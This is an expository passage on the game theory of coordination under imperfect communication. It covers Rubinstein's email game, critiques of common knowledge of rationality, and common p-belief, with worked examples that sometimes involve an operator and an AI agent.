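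Lederman points out that after one email has arrived, both players are certain that the enemy is unprepared and that the other will not attack. He finds this bizarre. Rubinstein himself found his result hard to believe, and suggested that the trouble came from theorists using mathematical induction when ordinary people do not.

In *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, Dulleck (2002) follows Stephen Morris in describing two ways to respond to the result. Theorists can deny that many orders of knowledge come close to common knowledge and measure closeness by probability, which leads to common p-belief. Or they can keep the intuition that the two are close and change their account of how players reason. The result may also simply come from the odd email system, which is worth checking.

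### Changing the email system

Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, shows that the result still holds when the messages have a more realistic timing structure, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. He says only that it may hold when players choose whether to communicate.

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (Dimitri, 2003) introduces a mediator who informs both generals in the same way, which removes the asymmetry between them. The players can then coordinate on the risky action if messages fail rarely enough for the payoffs at stake, even though they have at most mutual knowledge. Suppose the mediator emails each general separately when the enemy is unprepared, and each email fails independently one time in ten. A general who receives his email assigns probability 0.9 to the other having received one. This exceeds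 the 2/3 needed to justify attacking, so if each expects the other to attack on receiving an email, both are right to do so. They have far less knowledge of each other's knowledge than Rubinstein's generals would have after nine emails.

Rubinstein observed that a limit on the number of replies also makes an attack possible. *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game* (De Jaegher, 2007) analyses a version with such a limit. In equilibrium, each player can take the risky action once he has received every message he could receive. The sender of the last possible message expects no reply, so silence afterwards does not worry him. The table below applies this pattern to the two generals with M = 2 and ε = 1/10. The payoffs are averages for nights when the enemy is unprepared.

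| Emails allowed | Probability of joint attack | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 66% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| No limit | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Requiring more confirmations makes a joint attack less likely, because all of them must arrive. A prefers one confirmation to none, since he then never attacks alone, but B would rather not have to send it. If two or more are required, at least one of these options would be better for both generals. Even with a limit on the number of confirmations, they may settle on never attacking, because that is also an equilibrium.

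De Jaegher mentions a legal rule that serves as such a limit. Under the postal acceptance rule, someone who accepts an offer by letter is bound as soon as the letter is posted, even if nobody acknowledges it. One rationale is that the parties might otherwise demand acknowledgements of acknowledgements and never have a valid contract.

### Letting the players choose whether to reply

In most conversations, people decide whether to answer. *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) studies a version of the game in which players choose whether to send messages, and sending one lowers the sender's payoff. This version has several equilibria, including one where the informed player sends a single message and both players take the risky action if it arrives, and another where everyone ignores messages.

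In de Jaegher's version of their game, longer exchanges can also be equilibria, provided that sending and reading messages takes little effort. In his example, Rowena has invited Colin to the cinema. If she expects him to go only after several confirmations, she will want to know that those confirmations arrived, which justifies Colin in asking for them. They can get stuck in this habit even though both would prefer a shorter exchange.

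His contribution is to consider replies that don't prove the previous message arrived, since a person can say "OK" without having heard anything. Suppose a long exchange is customary and Colin sends Rowena an "OK" that confirms nothing. To deter this, Rowena would have to stay at home and still send the next confirmation, so that Colin went to the cinema alone. But if she is staying at home, she has no reason to pay for another message. Her threat is therefore not credible, which rules out exchanges of five or more messages.

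A different argument rules out exchanges of three or four messages. If Rowena sends a message that Colin wasn't expecting, he should ask why she went to the expense. She gains nothing from it if she plans to stay at home, so she must hope to meet him. He should therefore treat the message as an attempt to rescue their meeting, and he should go. If players reason this way, the only equilibria left are those with one message, or one message and one confirmation.

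This argument requires stronger assumptions about rationality than the equilibrium does, because players must draw the right conclusion from messages that nobody was supposed to send. It also applies less well to software that can send only genuine receipts, where de Jaegher finds that the wasteful exchanges are stable even in his evolutionary analysis.

Extra confirmations may do less harm in larger groups. De Jaegher (2015), in *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game*, finds that more than two players may settle on equilibria in which they require only a few of the available confirmations. With two players, making more confirmations available always lowers the probability that they act together.

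Rubinstein's conclusion therefore depends heavily on a chain of automatic replies with no agreed end. Lederman thinks the conclusion has a problem even if we leave the email system unchanged.

### The assumption that everyone is known to be rational

His objection is the same one he made to the coordinated attack theorem, that it assumes common belief in the generals' rationality. The induction here rests on four assumptions.

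- Both generals are rational, meaning that each takes the action with the highest average payoff according to his own probabilities.
- Both start with the correct prior probabilities and update them correctly on the number of emails their own computer has sent.
- They have common knowledge of the payoffs, the failure rate and the way the email system works.
- They have common knowledge that both are rational. Strictly, Lederman's assumption is common certainty, since the players could in principle be wrong.

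With these payoffs, the first two steps of the induction require only that the generals are rational. In the third step, A stays because he expects B to stay if the first email got lost, so A must be certain that B is rational. In the fourth, B must be certain that A is rational and that A is certain of B's rationality. Each further step requires one more order of certainty, so the proof that nobody attacks after any number of emails requires every order of certainty.

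Lederman shows with a new counterexample that no finite order would be enough here either. In the counterexample, each general has two possible types. A type consists of a plan and a set of beliefs about the other general.

| Type | Whom he expects to face | Emails his computer must have sent before he attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A1, the "seed" | Certainly B1 | 1 |
| A2 | B1 with probability 0.6, B2 with probability 0.4 | 2 |
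| B1 | A1 with probability 0.6, A2 with probability 0.4 | 1 |
| B2 | Certainly A2 | 2 |

A1 is irrational because he attacks after one email even though he expects an average payoff of −11/19 from doing so. Lederman calls him the seed because his irrationality allows rational types to attack as well.

B1 is rational. Suppose his computer has sent one email. If he faces A1, A1 will attack whether or not that email arrived, so B1 gets 1 by attacking. If he faces A2, A2 will attack only if it arrived, so attacking gives B1 −11/19 on average. His average payoff from attacking is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−11/19) = 7/19, which is better than staying.

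A2 makes the same calculation one email later. Once his computer has sent two emails, he expects B1 to attack in any case and B2 to attack only if the second email arrived. His average is also 7/19. Once B2's computer has sent two emails, he is certain that A2's computer has sent at least two, so he expects A2 to attack and attacks too.

Suppose the actual generals are A2 and B2. Both are rational, and each is certain that the other is rational. They attack together on 72.9% of the nights when the enemy is unprepared, and A2 attacks alone on another 8.1%. Neither is the seed, but A2 attacks because he thinks he is probably facing B1, who would think he was probably facing the seed. Lederman adds that one can build similar models for any finite order of certainty about rationality.

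He gives the example of two generals who have never met. Each takes seriously the possibility that the other is a fanatic who would attack regardless of the danger to his soldiers, and that the other suspects the same of him. These generals may be able to coordinate where two generals with common knowledge of their rationality could not, so learning more about each other's rationality could make them less able to coordinate.

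He also argues that people can be rational without having this common knowledge. In ordinary decision theory, what a person should do depends on their beliefs, and they need not be certain of the laws of physics, let alone of a stranger's rationality. He compares common knowledge of rationality to the point masses of classical physics, which make the equations manageable and often give the right answer even though real objects, such as bridges, are not points.

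His example shows that rational generals could attack, but not that they would. It also requires quite a lot of suspected irrationality, since B1 attacks only if it gives the seed a probability of more than 11/30, or about 37%. A longer chain of types built in the same way would put the suspicion further from the actual generals, but every type in the chain would need at least that much confidence in a counterpart who attacks one step earlier. The kind of irrationality matters too, because suspecting that A might irrationally refuse to attack would only make B1 more cautious.

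Lederman claims only that at least one of the common knowledge assumptions is false. He thinks there is some evidence against common knowledge of rationality, because people in experiments often take the risky action after a few messages, and the most popular explanation is that they reason through only a limited number of steps.

### Players who reason only a few steps

Explanations of this kind sort players into levels. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically. A level-1 player responds to level 0, and each higher level responds to some mixture of the levels below it. Strzalecki applies this to the email game and begins by assuming that level-0 generals always attack.

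At level 1, A attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, and B attacks whenever an email arrives. Two level-1 generals therefore carry out the one-message plan without being ordered to.

A level-2 general's choice depends on which level he expects the other general to be. Suppose A's computer has sent one email. If A is certain that B is at level 1, he expects B to stay if the email got lost, and attacking is worth −11/19. If A thinks B is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1, attacking is worth 4/19, because a level-0 B attacks whatever happens. The calculation is the same as B1's, with a level-0 general in place of the seed, so the cut-off is again 11/30, now for the probability that B is at level 0.

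Many versions of the theory assume that all players believe their opponents are exactly one level below them. Then a level-k General A attacks only if his computer has sent more than k/2 emails, which means at least six at level 10. No single number of emails is enough for every level, and as the level rises without limit, behaviour approaches Rubinstein's prediction. But Strzalecki proves that if high-level players assign enough probability to opponents well below them, there is a number of emails after which players at every level can attack in equilibrium. This remains true if some players have no limit on their reasoning, as long as they make up less than a third of the population and know their own share.

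Limited reasoning is therefore not enough on its own, because Strzalecki's result also depends on what players believe about each other's limits. A brilliant general may attack because he thinks the other is probably less brilliant, while a general of middling ability who expects to face someone slightly less able may wait for more emails.

The result also depends on what level-0 players do. If they never attack, nobody else needs to either. Some theorists assume that level-0 players choose at random. If they attack half the time, a level-1 general facing these payoffs should stay, because he needs a probability of more than 2/3 that the other general will attack. Strzalecki's result still holds if he relaxes his assumption and lets level-0 generals wait for a large number of emails before attacking. They then seem much more sensible, but everyone else may have to wait longer.

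Dulleck gets a similar result from players who skip steps in the induction. In his "rough" induction, players don't distinguish every possible number of messages. To see why this helps, take an invented example in which neither general can tell five emails from any larger number, and both plan to attack once their computers have sent at least five. If A's computer has sent at least five, there is a 1/10 probability that his fifth email got lost, in which case B's computer has sent only four and B doesn't attack. With probability 9/10 the email arrived and B attacks. This is well above the 2/3 A needs, so he should attack too. And if B's computer has sent at least five, A's must have done so as well. If the generals could distinguish every number of emails, each would again have the doubt that stops him from attacking.

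### When the assumptions might hold

Lederman accepts Rubinstein's proof, which he reads as showing that players will never take the risky action if they have common knowledge of their rationality and of the other facts about the game. He objects to the inference, which he finds in a standard textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, that people need common knowledge to coordinate in everyday life. Morris (2002), in *Coordination, Communication, and Common Knowledge*, is more optimistic about the practical value of such puzzles and argues that they help to interpret the evidence on how people coordinate under uncertainty. Both could be right, because doubts about other people's doubts may affect what people do even if nobody reasons through every level of doubt.

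It is hard to think of two people who would fully meet the theorem's conditions, but two copies of the same program come closer. If each copy is built to maximise its average payoff and is given the information that the other is too, common knowledge of rationality is at least a reasonable description of their situation. They also won't lose count of the messages. Such programs could fail to coordinate where two less careful people would succeed. This would happen only if they exchanged automatic replies with no agreed end, and their designers could easily set one.

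An operator and an AI agent are much further from meeting the theorem's conditions. The operator is unlikely to be certain that the agent maximises a known payoff when it acts, and even less likely to be certain that the agent is certain of the same thing about the operator. So the theorem does not show that they will fail to coordinate. They may still fail, though, because each needs enough confidence that the other will act.

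In these models, that confidence comes from beliefs about how the other party behaves when a reply is missing. In the database case, the operator needs only the first message if they are certain that the agent switches whenever its check passes. If the operator suspects that the agent waits for a reply before switching, a longer exchange may not help much, since the agent might wait for the next reply too.

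## Common p-belief: approximate common knowledge measured by probability

However many emails Rubinstein's generals exchange, the one still waiting for a reply is unsure whether his last email arrived. The order of their mutual knowledge doesn't measure how unsure he is. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed measuring closeness to common knowledge by probability instead. According to *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020), they kept every level in the infinite list of conditions but required only belief with a certain minimum probability at each one. Liang contrasts Rubinstein's "almost-common" knowledge with this common "almost-knowledge".

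### The definition

A party p-believes an event if, given its information, it assigns the event a probability of at least p. An event is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end. If p is 1, common p-belief is equivalent to common knowledge, apart from complications about states with probability 0.

Confidence doesn't have to shrink from one level to the next. Suppose the mediator emails each general separately when the enemy is unprepared, and each email fails one time in ten. If both emails arrive, each general is certain that the enemy is unprepared, and gives probability 0.9 to the other having an email and being certain too. Each also gives probability 0.9 to the other having the same 0.9 confidence about him. The probability stays at 0.9 at every further level, instead of being multiplied by 0.9 each time, because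 all the levels are true in the same situation, when both emails have arrived.

Monderer and Samet call an event p-evident if everyone p-believes it whenever it occurs. "Both emails have arrived" is therefore 0.9-evident. They prove that an event E is common p-belief in a given state exactly when some p-evident event F occurs in that state and everyone p-believes E whenever F occurs. This is the fixed-point form of common p-belief. Aumann's public events are the special case in which p is 1.

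Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, extend the result to parties with infinitely many finely graded signals. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose F is p-evident and everyone p-believes E whenever F occurs. When F occurs, everyone gives F a probability of at least p, so everyone gives at least p to everyone p-believing E. The same step then gives the next level, and every level after it, as in the induction rule for common knowledge.
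- Now suppose E is common p-belief. Since parties know their own beliefs, each level implies the one before it, so the levels form a series of ever narrower events. Every party gives each of these events at least p, and therefore also gives at least p to all of them occurring together. So "E is common p-belief" is itself a p-evident event.

If p is below 1, an event can be common p-belief and still be false. Suppose the database copy is sound 99% of the time and neither the operator nor the agent can check it. Both assign probability 0.99 to the copy being sound, and both know this about each other. It is then common 0.99-belief that the copy is sound, even on days when it is faulty.

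Other authors use slightly different definitions. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) describes a stricter one, in which each party must assign probability at least p to both the event and the previous level being true. The difference is small when p is close to 1, because any event that is common 0.95-belief meets the stricter definition with p = 0.9.

### Finding where an event is common p-belief

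The states in which E is common p-belief form the largest p-evident event throughout which everyone p-believes E. Oyama (2018), in *Review on Common Beliefs*, gives a short proof for a closely related definition. This leads to a simple procedure:

1. Keep only the states in which everyone p-believes E.
2. Discard any state in which some party gives the remaining states a total probability of less than p.
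3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to discard.

E is common p-belief in the states that remain. With infinitely many states, the discarding may never stop, and E is then common p-belief only in the states that survive every round.

The first example is the email game with ε = 1/10, but with only one email and no reply. There are three states: the enemy is prepared and A sends nothing (probability 0.5), the email gets lost (0.05), or the email arrives (0.45). E is the event that the enemy is unprepared, and we try p = 0.9.

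A is certain of E whenever he has sent the email. B is certain of E if the email arrives, but otherwise gives E a probability of only 1/11. Step 1 therefore leaves only the state in which the email arrives. B knows when the email has arrived. A cannot tell whether it arrived or got lost, so he gives its arrival probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. This just meets the 0.9 threshold, so the state is not discarded. When the email arrives, it is therefore common 0.9-belief that the enemy is unprepared. Morris and Shin show that, in general, a single message that arrives creates common (1 − ε)-belief.

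In the next case, the computers send automatic replies until an email gets lost, and p = 1/2. B again can p-believe E only after receiving at least one email, so step 1 leaves all the states in which A's first email arrived. Step 2 then discards these states one by one.

| Emails sent by A and B | Who gives the remaining states too little | Probability given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | A, who has had no reply to his first email | 9/19 |
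| 2 and 1 | B, who has had no reply to his first email | 9/19 |
| 2 and 2 | A, who has had no reply to his second email | 9/19 |
| 3 and 2 | B, who has had no reply to his second email | 9/19 |

The table continues in the same way forever, and every state is eventually discarded. So however many emails arrive, it is never common p-belief that the enemy is unprepared, for any p of 1/2 or more. The highest level the generals can reach is common 9/19-belief, or about 0.47. They reach it when the first email arrives, and further emails don't raise it. Making the emails more reliable hardly helps, because the maximum is (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which approaches 1/2 as ε shrinks but never reaches it.

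The database exchange lies between these two channels because it ends after one confirmation. Suppose the copy is faulty half the time and each message fails one time in ten. At p = 0.9, step 1 leaves the states Delivered and Confirmed. In Delivered, the agent has received no confirmation and assigns a probability of only 9/19 to "ready" having arrived, so step 2 discards this state. In Confirmed, the agent is certain that both messages arrived. The operator cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived, but assigns a probability of 0.9 that it did. Step 2 discards nothing else, so the soundness of the copy is common 0.9-belief in Confirmed, although it is not common knowledge in any state.

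### Acting on a single message

With M = 2, the generals' threshold M/(M + 1) is 2/3. If there are no replies, the one-message plan meets this threshold and is an equilibrium. A assigns probability 0.9 to B attacking, so his expected payoff from attacking is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, compared with 0 for staying in camp. B should attack if the email arrives, because he is then certain of success, and stay in camp if it doesn't.

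General A attacks even on nights when the email gets lost, because he cannot tell them apart from nights when it arrives. Each general attacks whenever he assigns a probability of at least 2/3 to there being common 2/3-belief that the enemy is unprepared. He can therefore attack when there is no such common belief, and so he risks attacking alone.

The size of M determines how reliable a single message must be.

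| Loss from acting alone (M) | Threshold M/(M + 1) | Highest message loss A can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With endless replies, common p-belief never reaches 1/2, so it stays below the threshold whenever M is 1 or more. Making the emails more reliable would therefore not let these generals attack, but switching off the replies would.

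### Why more information can make things worse

Oddly, the generals do better with less information, because A loses confidence when an expected reply doesn't come. If no reply is due, he stays 90% confident that his email arrived. If replies are automatic, he gets one 81% of the time and becomes certain that his email arrived. The other 19% of the time he hears nothing, and his confidence falls to 9/19. His average confidence is still 0.9, because 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 9/19 = 0.9. But when he hears nothing, his confidence is now below the threshold, which is enough for Rubinstein's induction to work.

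Morris gives an extreme example in which accurate information makes common p-belief fail. An event has a high prior probability and neither party has any information at first, so the event is common p-belief in every state for a high p. He then gives each party some accurate information, arranged much like the endless emails. For any p of 1/2 or more, the event is no longer common p-belief in any state.

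Morris calls an event weak common p-belief if it is common p-belief given the parties' actual information, or would be if they ignored some of it. Under endless replies, the enemy's unpreparedness becomes weak common 0.9-belief as soon as the first email arrives, because ignoring the later emails turns the channel into the one without replies. This doesn't help a strategic general, because once A notices that no reply has come, he has a reason to stay in camp, and he can't remove that reason by choosing to ignore the missing reply.

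A designer can leave out endless replies, but Morris and Shin point out that people often have to act on information that they had no chance to design. Kajii and Morris give an example in which two people each read a number from a scale that runs in a circle from 0 to 1. All readings are equally likely, and each person knows only that the other's reading is within a small distance of their own, in either direction. Suppose this distance is 0.01, and take the event that neither reading falls in a certain red zone. (The red zone and the numbers are invented, but the result holds for any event that rules out some stretch of the circle, provided the distance is small enough.)

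A person whose reading is just outside the red zone thinks the other person's reading is inside it with probability nearly 1/2. At p = 0.9, the procedure discards every reading within 0.008 of the zone. People just beyond this strip then have the same doubt about whether the other person's reading is in it, so the next round discards another 0.008 on each side. Within 63 rounds, the procedure has discarded the whole circle. The event is therefore never common 0.9-belief, even when both readings are on the opposite side of the circle from the red zone. A smaller distance between the readings only makes the procedure take longer. But if the readings always agree exactly, the event is common knowledge whenever it is true.

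An operator and an AI agent could face a similar problem if they watch separate meters and should act together only when the load is outside a danger zone. A single shared reading would solve the problem, but better meters would not.

In each of these examples, the problem arises only when p is at least about 1/2. For p below 1/2, there is a guarantee, reported by Morris and Shin, that Kajii and Morris proved for parties with a common prior. If an event has a prior probability of 1 − δ, the probability that it is common p-belief is at least 1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p), whatever information the parties receive. For example, this lower bound is 97% when δ is 0.01 and p is 0.4. The guarantee doesn't help in the generals' game, where the threshold is below 1/2 only if M is less than 1.

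### The sufficiency theorem

The one-email plan is an instance of a general result about strict equilibria, which are plans where any party that changed its action alone would do strictly worse. Morris and Shin state the result for games with a finite number of parties and actions, and treat it as a special case of Monderer and Samet's theorems. If a plan is a strict equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, then for some p below 1 it is still a strict equilibrium when the payoffs are only common p-belief.

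This p comes from the parties' payoffs. Suppose that, compared with any other action, a party gains at least g by playing its part in the plan if the others play theirs, and loses at most L if they don't. The party should then play its part whenever it assigns a probability of at least L/(L + g) to the others playing theirs. For the generals, g is 1 and L is M, so the threshold is again M/(M + 1). In a strict equilibrium g is greater than 0, so the threshold is below 1. The number of actions has to be finite because otherwise the gains over some alternatives might be arbitrarily close to 0, and no positive g would work for all of them.

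Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, proves that the parties can follow such a plan wherever the payoffs are common p-belief:

1. Set p to the threshold. Require each party to play its part whenever it p-believes that the payoffs are common p-belief.
2. Let the parties settle into an equilibrium in all other situations, taking this requirement as given.
3. Now remove the requirement. Any party that was subject to it gives at least p to the payoffs being common p-belief, and so to the others playing their parts. This meets the threshold, so the party would choose to play its part anyway.

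The plans from steps 1 and 2 are therefore an equilibrium even without the requirement. The third step works because common p-belief is p-evident. Mutual knowledge of a high order does not have this property. After a thousand emails, a general may be certain of a great deal about what the other knows, yet still assign a probability below 1/2 to the other having reached the same level. Oyama's version assumes that a party in the third step is certain of its own payoffs. If the party is only confident of them, p must be somewhat higher to cover that doubt also.

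He also states the result in terms of prior probability. If the payoffs are almost certain to be common p-belief for p close to 1, there is an equilibrium in which the parties almost certainly follow the plan. This holds even without a common prior, which matters for an operator and an AI system because their starting probabilities may differ. Each must be confident enough by its own probabilities, but they don't have to agree on the figures. The theorem shows only that acting together remains an equilibrium, and waiting may be one as well.

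Common p-belief that the enemy is unprepared is also necessary for the generals to attack together in equilibrium. A general who attacks must assign probability at least p = M/(M + 1) to the enemy being unprepared and the other general attacking. So whenever both attack, each p-believes that both are attacking, which makes their joint attack a p-evident event. Each also p-believes that the enemy is unprepared, so by the fixed-point form they have common p-belief that it is. Morris proves a more general result for games with two actions, including that no plan to act in a wider set of states survives if the parties repeatedly rule out actions that could not be best.

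The argument assumes that nobody attacks without enough confidence. Lederman's "seed" does attack without it, so the rational types in his counterexample can attack together without common p-belief.

Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, ask when two situations are similar enough for parties to behave similarly in them. They call an event approximate common knowledge if it is common p-belief with p close to 1. In their measure, two descriptions of the parties' information are close if, with high probability, the parties have approximate common knowledge that their beliefs are close under both. They prove that this is the most permissive measure under which small changes in information lead to small changes in equilibrium outcomes in every game. Monderer and Samet reached a similar conclusion in a narrower setting, in *Proximity of Information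 in Games with Incomplete Information*.

Bergemann and his colleagues also find that their measure reduces to an ordinary comparison of probabilities if the parties can only be in a fixed, finite number of informational positions. This is true of an exchange with an agreed end, but not of a chain of replies with no limit. For larger groups, *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) adapts common p-belief to parties connected by a network and derives a fixed-point property for that version too.

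### Iterated p-belief

Iterated p-belief is a slightly different definition that looks equally natural. An event is iterated p-belief if A p-believes it, A p-believes that B p-believes it, A p-believes that B p-believes that A p-believes it, and so on, and the same is true starting with B. Each of these statements is about one chain of beliefs, whereas common p-belief requires each party to assign probability at least p to everyone meeting the previous level's condition at once.

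When p is 1, the two definitions are equivalent, because someone who is certain of several things separately is also certain of all of them together. This is not true of lower probabilities. Morris illustrates the difference with six equally likely states, numbered 1 to 6, and an event E that occurs in states 1, 2 and 3. Party 1 cannot tell state 1 from state 2, or state 5 from state 6, but can distinguish every other pair. Party 2 knows only whether the state is one of 1, 3 and 4, or one of 2, 5 and 6.

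Suppose the actual state is 3 and p is 0.6. Party 1 is certain that E has occurred. Party 2 considers states 1, 3 and 4 equally likely, so it gives E a probability of 2/3. The table below compares two statements about party 1 in these three states.

| Statement | State 1 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 p-believes E | True | True | False |
| Party 1 p-believes that party 2 p-believes E | False | True | True |

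Party 2 gives each statement a probability of 2/3, which is above the 0.6 threshold. All the longer chains also meet the threshold, so E is iterated 0.6-belief in state 3. But party 2 gives a probability of only 1/3 to both statements being true, because both are true only in state 3. E is therefore not common 0.6-belief there. The procedure confirms this, since it leaves states 1 and 3 first, then only state 3, then no states.

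Common p-belief always implies iterated p-belief, but the reverse does not hold even approximately. Morris proves that a very high iterated belief does not guarantee even a moderate common belief. For any p below 1, and any r above 1/2 but no higher than p, he constructs a case in which an event is almost certain to be iterated p-belief but is never common r-belief.

For p = 0.999 and r = 0.501, his construction has roughly 5 × 10^13213 states, although he proves only that a gap of this size requires at least nine states. He also shows that the number of states limits how far iterated belief and common p-belief can differ. In a model with n states, iterated belief at 1 − (1 − p)/2^n is enough for common p-belief. With four states and p = 0.9, that level is about 0.994. The difference is therefore less of a concern in a small model, but the required level quickly approaches certainty as the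 model grows.

The gap can determine what parties do. Morris applies his construction to a game in which each party gets 9 if both act, a party that acts alone gets −10, and a party that waits gets 0. Acting is therefore worthwhile only if the other party will act with probability at least 10/19. The parties are almost certain to have iterated p-belief that these are the payoffs, with p as close to 1 as one likes. Yet one party has a reason not to act after one particular signal, and if both parties reason through all the consequences of this, neither ever acts.

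### Which notion answers which question

Iterated p-belief is relevant when parties adjust to each other's past behaviour. Morris imagines two parties playing a game many times, with new information each time. Each keeps the same plan long enough to learn how it performs, then both switch to the best reply to the other's previous plan. B's new plan is to act whenever B assigns enough probability to A acting under A's previous plan. A's next plan is to act whenever A assigns enough probability to B acting under that new plan. Each revision adds another level of belief about the other party, as in the definition of iterated p-belief. Morris admits he chose this process because it fits the definition exactly, not because it is especially realistic.

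Weak common p-belief matters for a different question, namely how far two parties' estimates can differ when each is aware of the other's. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) offers an alternative for such questions, defined for arbitrary probability spaces.

| Question | What matters |
|---|---|
| Can strategic agents act together in equilibrium? | Common p-belief, with p at least M/(M + 1) in the generals' game |
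| Will they go on acting together if each keeps adjusting to the other's last plan? | Iterated p-belief |
| How far can their estimates differ once each is aware of the other's? | Weak common p-belief |
| Will agents that reliably follow fixed rules usually act together? | A sufficiently reliable channel |

Common p-belief is the relevant notion for an operator and an AI agent who each decide afresh at the moment of acting. To measure it, one can look for a single event, such as the arrival of one agreed message, and ask how much probability each party gives to that event whenever it occurs. This is better than asking each of them separately how confident they are about every level, because high answers would establish iterated p-belief, but not that either party is confident of all the levels at once.

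## When approximate common knowledge is enough for coordination, and when it is not

Two generals who reassess the risks at dawn can attack together only if they have common p-belief that the enemy is unprepared, with p at least M/(M + 1). In slightly different circumstances, some generals can coordinate with much less, while others fail even when p is very close to 1. Morris and Shin work through several such cases. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below assume that M = 2, ε = 1/10, and the enemy is equally likely to be prepared or unprepared.

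### Fixed rules and fresh decisions

In the worst channel so far, the computers reply automatically until an email gets lost. Strategic generals never attack on this channel, because it is never common 1/2-belief that the enemy is unprepared. Generals who always obey orders can still use the one-message plan, in which A attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared and B attacks if at least one email arrives. With this plan, they attack together on 90% of the nights when the enemy is unprepared.

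The two pairs of generals differ in how A responds to silence. Before the night begins, A would gladly agree to this plan. But if he sends an email and gets no reply, attacking is worth −11/19 on average, so he would rather stay in camp. If he is under orders he attacks anyway, but a strategic general stays, and the other general can predict this.

Morris and Shin point out that the generals fail to coordinate only if they are free to reconsider and have different interests. Their interests differ because A would much rather B attacked alone than attack alone himself. If they can commit themselves in advance, or if their interests are the same, they can attack together with high probability.

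A short calculation that goes beyond Morris and Shin's shows that binding one general is enough, if it is the right one. Suppose A must attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, but B is free to choose. If B receives an email, B knows that A is attacking and attacks too. If not, B gives probability 10/11 to a prepared enemy and stays in camp. This is the same plan as before, so it works just as well. If only B is bound, A waits for B's first reply before attacking. As a result, they attack together on 81% of the nights when the enemy is unprepared, and B attacks alone on 9%.

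Morris and Shin expect coordination to be easier in computer networks than in markets, because processors usually follow their protocols. They also note that computer scientists have reasons to want more than good average performance, since designers often need a guaranteed minimum and computing the best protocol may be impossible in practice.

### When both parties bear the loss

In the game so far, a general who stays in camp loses nothing when the other attacks alone. Morris and Shin change the payoffs so that both generals lose M in that case.

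| If the enemy is unprepared | B attacks | B stays |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | 1, 1 | −M, −M |
| **A stays** | −M, −M | 0, 0 |

If A thinks B will attack with probability p, attacking is worth p − (1 − p)M to A and staying in camp is worth −pM. Attacking is better if p is greater than M/(2M + 1). With M = 2, the threshold is 0.4 instead of 2/3. It stays below 1/2 however large M is, because staying in camp now risks the same loss as attacking.

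This is low enough for the generals to attack even with endless automatic replies. When the first email arrives, they have common 9/19-belief that the enemy is unprepared, and 9/19 is more than 0.4. Suppose B attacks whenever he has an email. If A has had no reply, he expects to lose 11/19 by attacking but 18/19 by staying put, because there is a 9/19 chance that B has the email and will attack without him. So A attacks, and B has good reason to attack as soon as he receives an email.

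Even if an outage hurts everyone in a company, the threshold may stay above 1/2, because a large loss has to be shared almost equally for the threshold to fall below that. If the party that waits bears only a fraction s of the loss M, the same calculation gives a threshold of M/(M + 1 + sM), which is below 1/2 only if s is greater than 1 − 1/M. The waiting party must therefore bear more than half the loss when M = 2, more than 8/9 when M = 9, and about 99% when M = 99. If M is 99 and the waiting party bears 90% of the loss, the threshold is about 52%. That is far lower than the 99% threshold when the waiting party bears none of the loss, but still too high for generals whose computers never stop replying.

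### A high prior probability

If the threshold p is below 1/2, the generals can also rely on a guarantee that Kajii and Morris (1995) proved in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*. Whatever messages the generals exchange, the enemy's unpreparedness is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p), where δ is the prior probability that the enemy is prepared.

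The formula comes from the procedure for finding common p-belief. Suppose p = 0.4 and δ = 0.01. The procedure first discards the states in which the enemy is prepared, which have a total probability of 0.01. It then discards a further cell only if the states remaining in it make up less than 40% of the cell's probability. The states already discarded make up more than 60%, so the newly discarded states have less than 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of their probability. Each discarded state can lead to further discards only through the other party's cells, and only once. The total discarded probability is therefore at most 0.01 + 0.0067 + 0.0044 + ... = 0.03, so the enemy's unpreparedness is common 0.4-belief with a probability of at least 97%.

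At p = 1/2 the ratio between successive losses reaches 1, so the losses need not shrink. Kajii and Morris show that the guarantee then disappears. For any prior probability below 1, they can arrange the parties' information so that some event with that probability is never common p-belief. When p is below 1/2, their bound is the best possible.

For generals who share the losses, p is M/(2M + 1), and the bound simplifies to 1 − δ(M + 1). Under any communication system, there is an equilibrium in which they attack together at least this often.

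| Shared loss (M) | Threshold | Joint attack if δ = 0.01 | Joint attack if δ = 0.1 | δ at which the guarantee runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | At least 97% | At least 70% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 47.4% | At least 90% | No guarantee | 10% |
| 99 | 49.7% | No guarantee | No guarantee | 1% |

The percentages in the third and fourth columns are shares of all nights, including those when the enemy is prepared. For example, with M = 2 and δ = 0.01, the generals can attack together on at least 97% of nights, compared with 99% under perfect communication. Never attacking is also still an equilibrium, so they might settle on that instead.

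The bound gives no guarantee once δ reaches 1/(M + 1), but coordination can still succeed, because the bound covers the worst possible arrangement of information and most arrangements are better. In the example with endless emails and shared losses, δ was 0.5, far too high for the guarantee, yet the generals could still attack together on 90% of the nights when the enemy was unprepared.

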